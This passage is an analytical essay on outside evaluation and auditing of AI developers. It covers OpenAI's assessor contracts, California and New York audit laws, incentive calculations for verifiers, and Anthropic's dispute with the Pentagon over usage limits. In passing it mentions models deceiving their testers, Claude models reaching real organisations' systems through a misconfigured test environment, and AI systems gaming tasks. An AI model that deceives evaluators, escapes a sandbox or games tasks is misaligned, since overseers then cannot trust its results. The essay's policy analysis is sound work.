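Another gap is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify that kind of claim. thezvi welcomes Goodfire's help but says that its project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The Information reportedly found that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Such help may well make the models safer, but an operator should not count it as an independent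 check.

In these first arrangements, the evaluator with the widest access has the closest commercial ties to the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture and lets it see roughly what an employee sees. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI and has six weeks of access to what OpenAI agrees to show it. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference may reflect how each developer approaches outside evaluation. Anthropic's talks with METR will be a better test of whether access depends on commercial ties, because METR would use its own funding and would want employee-level access.

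### Who has the last word on a report

Transluce has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

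Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one.

Suppose Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests fails to detect deception in a model already on sale, and that an internal model deceives its testers far more often. Transluce could publish the first finding, though perhaps without the supporting transcripts. The second would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete report, but Transluce could not publish it. This restriction matters a good deal if Apollo is right that some of the most serious risks come from unreleased models.

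Apollo's terms deal more directly with pressure to soften a report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

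Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. The assessors respond that they can describe the restrictions publicly. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce will list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, and will document its working conditions under AEF-1.

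Meta-transparency protects readers because someone who learns that OpenAI refused five requests for access can trust the report less. It protects them less when the evaluator cannot describe what is missing. If a report says "OpenAI removed evidence that affected our conclusion", readers cannot tell whether the evidence was a trade secret or showed a serious failure. An outsider who could read the unredacted report could tell. Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute about redactions goes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, which oversees OpenAI but belongs to its parent organisation.

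One of OpenAI's seven principles is that developers should have time to fix the problems an evaluator finds before the evaluator publishes them. Publishing a jailbreak at once would help attackers, so a short delay protects the public. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that managers ignored a warning six months ago. A contract could allow a fixed delay for weaknesses that attackers might exploit and a much shorter one for other findings.

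### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much from employees, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees more cautious. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three were safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face.

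OpenAI disputed their account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors, that working closely with independent safety organisations remained central to its safety work, and that it was completing contracts with assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed researchers or to outsiders. He feared OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

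Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee who tells an evaluator more than a manager has approved helps the evaluation and may also break a confidentiality policy. Neither side has said enough publicly to decide between the accounts, which would require knowing what the three people shared, what the policy allowed, and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way when no evaluator was involved.

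Even if OpenAI acted properly, the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because a researcher who doesn't know exactly what is allowed has good reason to say nothing. Under the November terms, Apollo's team can speak freely only to people on a list that OpenAI approves. This makes the rules clearer, but people with awkward information may not be on the list. Balesni recalls that in his last week at the company he heard outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

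California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But much of what an evaluator needs from employees is more ordinary, such as which alerts the team has learned to ignore. Employees and courts may not consider this a serious risk.

### An independent evaluator can still be wrong

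Irregular is the outside firm whose misconfigured test machines let Anthropic's Claude models into the systems of three real organisations. Models from Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests that Irregular ran.

An engineer who tried to open an ordinary web page from one of Irregular's machines would probably have found out within a minute that they were online. Asking who paid Irregular, or what else it sold, would not have revealed this. A developer should therefore inspect an evaluator's test environment before running a model in it, just as the evaluator inspects the developer's safeguards.

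When several developers use the same evaluator, its mistakes affect all of their results. If four developers hire one firm whose test for hacking ability has a flaw that makes every model look harmless, all four will receive good results, and an outsider might take their agreement as reassurance. Checkers built on the same model can share errors in the same way. Developers will find it hard to avoid sharing evaluators because there are so few specialist firms.

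Even careful evaluators work with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn anything from a test beyond the exact settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that results are less reliable for groups of agents than for a single model. Mallen doesn't think the work is futile, though. He sees fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems game a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal. Evaluators can support a narrow claim like this much better than a general claim that a model is safe.

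### What the laws and standards require

California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a company to have an audit.

AB 1405 covers auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The law's rules on conflicts, summarised by CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and Mondaq, resemble those in financial auditing:

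- Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.
- They may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements because California's accountancy board already supervises them.

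Accenture's work at Anthropic would test the first rule, because the two companies' joint business group looks like a relationship that could impair an auditor's objectivity. But much of what embedded evaluators do, such as looking for deception during training, may not count as a covered audit, because it doesn't assess compliance with state law. A company could then avoid the rule by describing the same people as evaluators.

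SB 813 adds a voluntary tier. An auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can apply to become an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that the state designates to assess AI developers or systems. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and any funding relevant to its independence. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A Mondaq article calls the phrase unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If they do, a company has a reason to buy an audit and to prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find many problems.

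Newsom shortened the timetable on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must now publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, and the procedures for suspending and terminating one, by 1 May 2027. The order also moves the deadline for AB 1405's registry of auditors from 1 January 2029 to 2027, but Mondaq's summary gives the new date as 1 May in one place and 1 December in another.

The order also told the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026, the same day OpenAI announced its four assessors. The agency had to consider whether the state should place IVOs inside frontier developers, and whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. It also had to consider a government-verified "kill switch" and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. If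 California placed IVOs inside developers, evaluators could have a legal basis for the access that OpenAI's assessors now have to negotiate.

Other rules and proposals differ in what they ask of developers and in what happens if someone ignores them:

| Rule | Status | What it asks of developers, or offers them | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (California) | Law | Nothing directly, since it regulates auditors | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
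| SB 813 (California) | Law | A voluntary audit by a state-designated IVO | Suspension or loss of IVO status |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law | Certification by one of up to five approved IVOs, which helps in court without giving full protection | Approval by the state's consumer-protection department |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | The largest frontier developers must retain a licensed IVO | Government licensing, and reports to federal overseers |
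| White House accord | Voluntary pledge of September 2026 | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | The signatories' word |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard for evaluators | Nothing directly, though it sets expectations about time and access | Public disclosure of the conditions and conflicts |

Of these, only the FRONTIER Act would force a developer to accept an outside check, and Congress has not passed it. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". It does not specify who should choose the evaluator or what the evaluator may see. It has had some effect, since OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Europe's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large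 developers engage outside evaluators, NPR reports.

AEF-1 has no power over developers, but it may still be the most useful of the voluntary measures. Because SecureBio followed it, anyone can find out that the evaluation of Astra took four business days. Even without a new law, customers could disregard any evaluation that lacks such a disclosure.

### Should developers pay their own verifiers?

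The non-profit Fathom introduced its plan for IVOs in June 2025. The government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to test whether AI companies achieve them. Developers could choose among the licensed IVOs. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and several of the state measures also draw on its ideas.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has developed a similar idea, called "regulatory markets", partly with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold responsible for results. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They also argue that private regulators would be closer to the technology and that competition would push them to improve their tests. SecureBio's four days and OpenAI's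 four different sets of terms are examples of what happens without set rules.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the companies they assess as clients. He expects the threat of losing a licence to prevent this.

Scholl doubts that it would. He notes that Fathom's version omits the private regulator's power to impose meaningful penalties on a developer, which was part of the Hadfield and Clark proposal. A Fathom IVO that was unhappy with a client could do little except give up the fee. Scholl expects IVOs to apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost, much as the credit-rating agencies did before 2008. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay from the legal research group LawAI, makes a similar objection to the FRONTIER Act and the state schemes,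 under which developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs. The essay describes a version of SB 813 that would have shielded developers from liability, and treats the bill as dead. The version that Newsom signed gives developers less protection but still lets them choose their IVO.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that an IVO has *k* clients, each paying the same fee *F*. If it refuses to certify a client that falls short, it loses that client and *F*. If it certifies the client anyway, there is a probability *q* that the government finds out and takes away its licence, which costs it all its fees, *kF*. On money alone, the IVO does better to refuse only if

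*q* × *kF* > *F*, or *q* > 1/*k*.

An IVO with 20 clients has reason to be honest if the government catches more than one bad certificate in 20, but an IVO with two clients has reason to be honest only if the government catches more than half. There are few frontier developers, so each IVO would probably have few of them as clients. If Connecticut's five IVOs shared ten equal clients, for example, each would have two. The calculation leaves out professional pride, the value of a reputation for strictness and any work for smaller companies, all of which favour honesty.

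The chance of getting caught, *q*, is likely to be low when the government judges IVOs by outcomes, because a dangerously flawed model that an IVO has certified may do no visible harm for years. Fathom's plan therefore needs the government to re-examine the IVOs' work before anything goes wrong, as inspectors of financial auditors do. Freedman may well agree, but the government would then need much of the expertise that the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

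Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their size, and the fund would pay the evaluators. An evaluator could then refuse a certificate without losing income, but only if developers also lost the power to choose their evaluators, because otherwise it could still lose the assignment. Under those conditions, even a small chance of discovery would, in the calculation, make leniency not worth the risk. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in the long term, but a voluntary pool would be fragile because any company that disliked a finding could stop paying.

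A public body could choose the evaluators instead, with or without a common fund. The Gujarat trial gives this idea some support, although Scholl's worry about lost competition would apply if the body assigned evaluators at random. Access to developers' systems is a more immediate problem. AISI already has public money and a public mandate, yet it could not test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Having a public body appoint and pay evaluators would accomplish little unless the law also required developers to give them access.

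LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance for developers. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay claims out of its own capital, while an independent verification organisation (IVO) that makes the same mistake may lose its licence years later or face no penalty. The developer would still pay the premium and could still look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that ignored serious risks to win business would expect to lose money.

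Insurance works best for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough to pay for. An insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. If the limit is $1 billion, it pays the same for a $50 billion accident as for a $1 billion one, so it has little reason to investigate whether the larger one is possible. The disasters that most worry frontier evaluators are of the larger kind, and for those a developer would still need an evaluator it neither chose nor could dismiss. Insurers are better placed to press for checks on everyday failures, such as an AI purchasing agent that pays the wrong account, provided the injured party can prove what happened and someone is legally liable.

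## Which conflicts remain when the layer is independent of the vendor?

An operator that buys its governance layer from an unconnected supplier no longer depends on a model vendor to report faults in the vendor's own model. But the operator still writes the policy that the layer enforces. It can therefore set few restrictions and still have accurate records showing that its agent complied with all of them.

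### Two operators with perfect scores

Suppose two operators, A and B, each have a purchasing agent that makes 1,000 payments a month, 60 of them above €5,000. Operator A requires a person to approve every payment above €5,000. Operator B requires approval only above €500,000, and its agent never makes a payment that large. Both use the same independent layer, and it works perfectly.

| Per month | Operator A | Operator B |
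|---|---|---|
| Payments that followed the policy | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Compliance rate | 100% | 100% |
| Payments above €5,000 that a person reviewed | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

A compliance rate measures how often an agent follows its policy, not whether the policy is adequate. If two of the 60 large payments are fraudulent each month and reviewers catch three frauds in four, Operator A stops 18 frauds a year at this step and Operator B stops none. Better evidence of compliance would not reveal this difference. Operator B could send its logs to an outside witness and hire an auditor with top grades for all three kinds of independence, and the auditor could truthfully confirm that the agent followed the policy. Ghanem warns that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

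Operator B may have set the €500,000 threshold in good faith. It may match every invoice with a fixed-rule program and pay only suppliers it has known for years. Judging whether those safeguards are enough requires a benchmark that Operator B did not choose, such as its past fraud losses or the thresholds of similar companies.

Operator A's record may also make its human review look better than it is, because an employee who approves 60 payments in ten minutes has followed the policy. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's community forum Futurium, argues that such reviewers mainly provide someone to blame. Its main example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading law firm whose lawyers filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had invented. This one failure doesn't support the post's conclusion that no human review can keep up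 with AI, since it doesn't show how many errors the firm's lawyers caught. It is still a reason to record how long reviewers spend on each payment and how often they refuse one.

A company that pays fraudulent invoices loses its own money, so it has some reason to set a sensible threshold. Permissive policies are more worrying when outsiders bear the harm, as they often do in hiring.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

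New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

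The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. City guidance says employers need not act on an audit's results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

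Employers also essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. The law covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore run the same software on similar applicants, and only one will need an audit. An employer that says its recruiters give equal weight to the tool's score and to interviews has, much like Operator B, set a threshold that nothing crosses.

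In *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). The 267 employers with vacancies in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, and the sample favoured employers that hire Cornell University graduates.

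These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and they may have been right. An outsider cannot tell an employer that uses no such tool from one that uses a tool and hides a bad audit. The study calls this *null compliance*.

The audits that employers published probably show better results than the typical audit. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test. Several of these auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the results.

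The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and published the findings that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

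Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison therefore suggests that the department judged published audits poorly, but it does not cover employers that had published none.

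Sources disagree on whether the department could have acted against those employers. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential problems fully, so nobody has established how many were real. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

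Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases. In October 2026 the department also proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. But the city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a later state audit found the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

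### The supplier's conflicts

New York's auditors and the companies that supply governance layers have some of the same reasons to be lenient. An operator or a regulator can look for signs of each conflict, although none of these signs is proof:

| Conflict | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| The operator chooses and pays the supplier, and sets the alarm thresholds | Thresholds rise after a month with many alarms, or the operator changes supplier soon after a harsh report |
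| The supplier sells both the finding and the repair | Most findings are of kinds that the supplier charges to fix, and nobody else retests the repairs |
| The supplier could lose customers to a laxer rival | Default settings become looser over time, and bad findings stay with the customer |
| The supplier depends on a model vendor for access, sales or investment | The supplier reports fewer faults in that vendor's models when testers plant the same faults in several vendors' models |
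| Affected people have no say | No rule covers harm to them, and thousands of decisions produce almost no complaints |

An operator can weaken a layer without asking the supplier to hide anything. If the layer produces 300 alarms a month, the operator can raise the threshold until it produces 30, and the supplier can honestly report all 30. This can be sensible if most of the 300 were false alarms. To find out whether it was, someone has to examine a sample of the cases that no longer trigger an alarm.

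Selling the repair can distort a supplier's findings in opposite directions. Before the sale, the supplier gains by finding many faults, and after it, by finding that the repair worked. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), the founder and lead data scientist of the auditing company Eticas.ai, describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* how they collected audits made under Local Law 144 and then built software to help employers comply with it. Auditing experience is useful for building such a tool, which is why the two businesses tend to combine, and the paper openly discusses the law's limitations. But if a company audited employers that used its own compliance software, it would partly be judging its own work. California's new rules for AI auditors forbid this for the audits they cover.

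The evidence that suppliers fear losing clients to laxer rivals is indirect. New York's auditors knew that some clients were withholding audits that the law required them to publish. An auditor that made publication a condition of the job would presumably have lost some of these clients to one that did not. Credit-rating agencies faced the same choice before 2008. The pressure to be lenient is probably stronger for governance layers, because a layer that blocks fewer actions is also more convenient to use.

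Dependence on vendors is easier to document. Most employers that use hiring tools lease them, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. Some employers posted the same audit report as their vendor, so the 18 employers had only 13 different reports among them.

The supplier can also have financial ties to the vendor. According to a complaint in the Futurium post, AI laboratories profit twice, by selling the systems and by selling or partnering on the layer that monitors them. The post cites no contracts, but OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo fits that description. A buyer should know about any such partnership and ask how much of the supplier's income depends on it.

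### When a vendor refuses what an operator wants

Separating the layer from the vendor also removes a possible safeguard, because a vendor may insist on limits that the operator does not want, as Anthropic did with the US Department of Defense in 2026.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

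Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

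The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions in restricting Claude, but held that the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block work the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

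The rulings concern the government's legal powers and leave open who ought to decide how a military uses AI. The department's best argument is that it is accountable to Congress, the courts and, through the president, voters, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If every supplier could add its own exceptions to what the law allows, military plans would depend on the opinions of several companies, and a model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation.

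On the other hand, a company can reasonably decline to sell its product for every lawful purpose, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. "All lawful purposes" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. A program that can check whether a payment exceeds €5,000 can't decide whether a new form of surveillance is lawful. The department's own lawyers would usually decide that first, often in secret, and the people under surveillance might never learn enough to challenge it in court.

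The customer has the stronger case against limits that the vendor could change without warning, but not against limits that the vendor states before the customer signs. A contract could reflect both arguments by listing the forbidden uses, requiring notice before the vendor changes any restriction in the model, and sending disputes to a person with security clearance whom neither side employs.

Neither side's limits are permanent, however. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports that, in the same month as the dispute, Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safety measures. The company's chief scientist said unilateral commitments of this kind no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The article also says that the armed forces had already used Claude in operations in Venezuela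 and Iran, so Anthropic's two exclusions still allowed a great deal of military use.

Being able to change models easily protects an operator from its vendor, but it also weakens the vendor's limits on the operator, since those limits bind only while the operator needs that vendor. If the layer had enforced only the department's policy, the department could have replaced Claude with a less restricted model and kept a perfect compliance rate.

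### Who could defeat each safeguard?

A safeguard against a permissive operator has to work even when the operator would prefer it to fail. A useful question about each proposal is who could defeat it and how.

**Minimum rules.** A regulator could set rules that an operator may tighten but not relax, such as human approval for every payment above €5,000. Operator B could then avoid approval by splitting a €9,000 invoice into two payments of €4,500, unless the limit applied to the total paid to a supplier over a month. Operator B might also argue, as many New York employers did, that the rule did not apply to it. *Null Compliance* recommends defining a law's scope by what a tool is for, so that the law would cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score.

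Rules about results are harder to avoid by rewriting a policy. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect, and it forbids using postal codes as a proxy for protected characteristics such as race, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). New York State amended its law in December 2025 to recognise discrimination by effect, even without intent. An employer in New York City that publishes a bad impact ratio and changes nothing can therefore comply with Local Law 144 but still be liable under state law. It can defend itself by showing that the tool is job-related and necessary to the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would work as well.

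Governments can make minimum rules ineffective by not enforcing them. In April 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effect. A supplier of the layer could set its own minimums and refuse customers who wanted less, but those customers could go to a less strict rival.

**Two-person approval and a permanent record.** An operator could require two people to approve any loosening of a rule, and send a record of each change to an outside witness. This would stop one employee from raising the threshold to get an invoice paid. The approval requirement would do little if both approvers reported to the same manager, so one should work elsewhere in the company, for example in internal audit.

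This safeguard would miss Operator B if its threshold had been €500,000 from the first day, because nobody would have loosened it. The operator should therefore have to justify its first policy too, by comparing it with a published default. Managers can also loosen a rule without editing it, for instance by adding suppliers to an exemption list, so changes to such lists need the same two approvals.

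If Operator B had to publish its threshold and the number of payments that exceeded it, anyone could see that the rule did nothing. But a fraudster who knew the exact threshold could stay under it by sending invoices for €4,900. The operator could give the precise rule to its auditor and publish only how many payments a person reviewed.

An operator can also comply in a way that few people notice. The students in New York clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages, often without finding what they were looking for, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. One employer had removed its audit, which showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, before the study began, and researchers know this only because others had kept a copy. A public register that let employers add reports but not delete them would prevent such removals, and *Null Compliance*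 recommends a common repository.

An auditor could test the policy as well as whether the agent obeys it. For the two purchasing departments, the auditor would take last year's payments, including the known frauds, and count how many each rule would have sent to a person, which for Operator B would be zero.

The operator can defeat this audit by choosing a lenient auditor or by controlling the data. Local Law 144 lets employers leave some historical data out of an audit, such as a particular period, if they disclose it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

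| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 |
| January to March | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.40 |
| Year without January to March | 300 of 800 | 260 of 800 | 0.87 |

Leaving out three months raises the tool's ratio from below 0.8 to comfortably above it. There may be a good reason, for example if the vendor replaced a faulty version in April, so the auditor should publish both ratios and the reason. The city's rules also allow auditors to exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, to avoid unreliable numbers. The published audits left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason, many of them for indigenous people.

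**Complaint routes.** Affected people can report harm that the operator never looked for, but only if they know that an AI system was involved and whom to tell. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that there is no harm. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to New York's public hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

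California's SB 947, which applies from July 2027, deals with part of this problem. An employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must notify the employee and name a human contact, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. The employer could still defeat the purpose by giving that contact no power to change the decision.

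Courts offer a route that the operator doesn't control. National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for over 150 jobs through Workday's software and alleges that its AI discriminated against older applicants. In July 2024, a federal court allowed his claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers, who may also be liable. Local Law 144 gives job seekers no right to sue. The POWER Act, a bill announced in October 2026, would let individuals, workers and non-profits sue over many kinds of unlawful business practices in the city, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

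An outside body can also hear complaints. Meta created an Oversight Board whose decisions on individual posts bind the company. A Just Security article by one of the board's founding members describes how the board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams. The board now recruits its own members, but Meta remains the only contributor to the trust that funds it and may ignore its wider recommendations. The author, who has an obvious interest in the board's reputation, says Meta's funding has not compromised the board but still recommends an industry-wide fund.

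**Penalties.** Local Law 144 allows fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. If an employer has a one-in-fifty chance of paying that maximum, the expected cost is $10,950. *Null Compliance* suggests that an employer's lawyers may consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish a bad ratio that could help applicants sue for discrimination. A higher fine would help only if the city also became more likely to find the violation. The law could instead protect employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool promptly, but applicants the tool had already rejected might then lose compensation.

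The city's September 2026 settlement with the delivery company DoorDash combined a large penalty with a better chance of detecting violations. The city alleged that DoorDash had underpaid delivery workers, paid them late or not paid them at all. The company agreed to pay $131.5 million, of which $115 million goes to more than 260,000 workers, according to WilmerHale. It must also set up a monitoring system that lets workers send trip details directly to the city, so officials can compare the company's records with the workers' own accounts.
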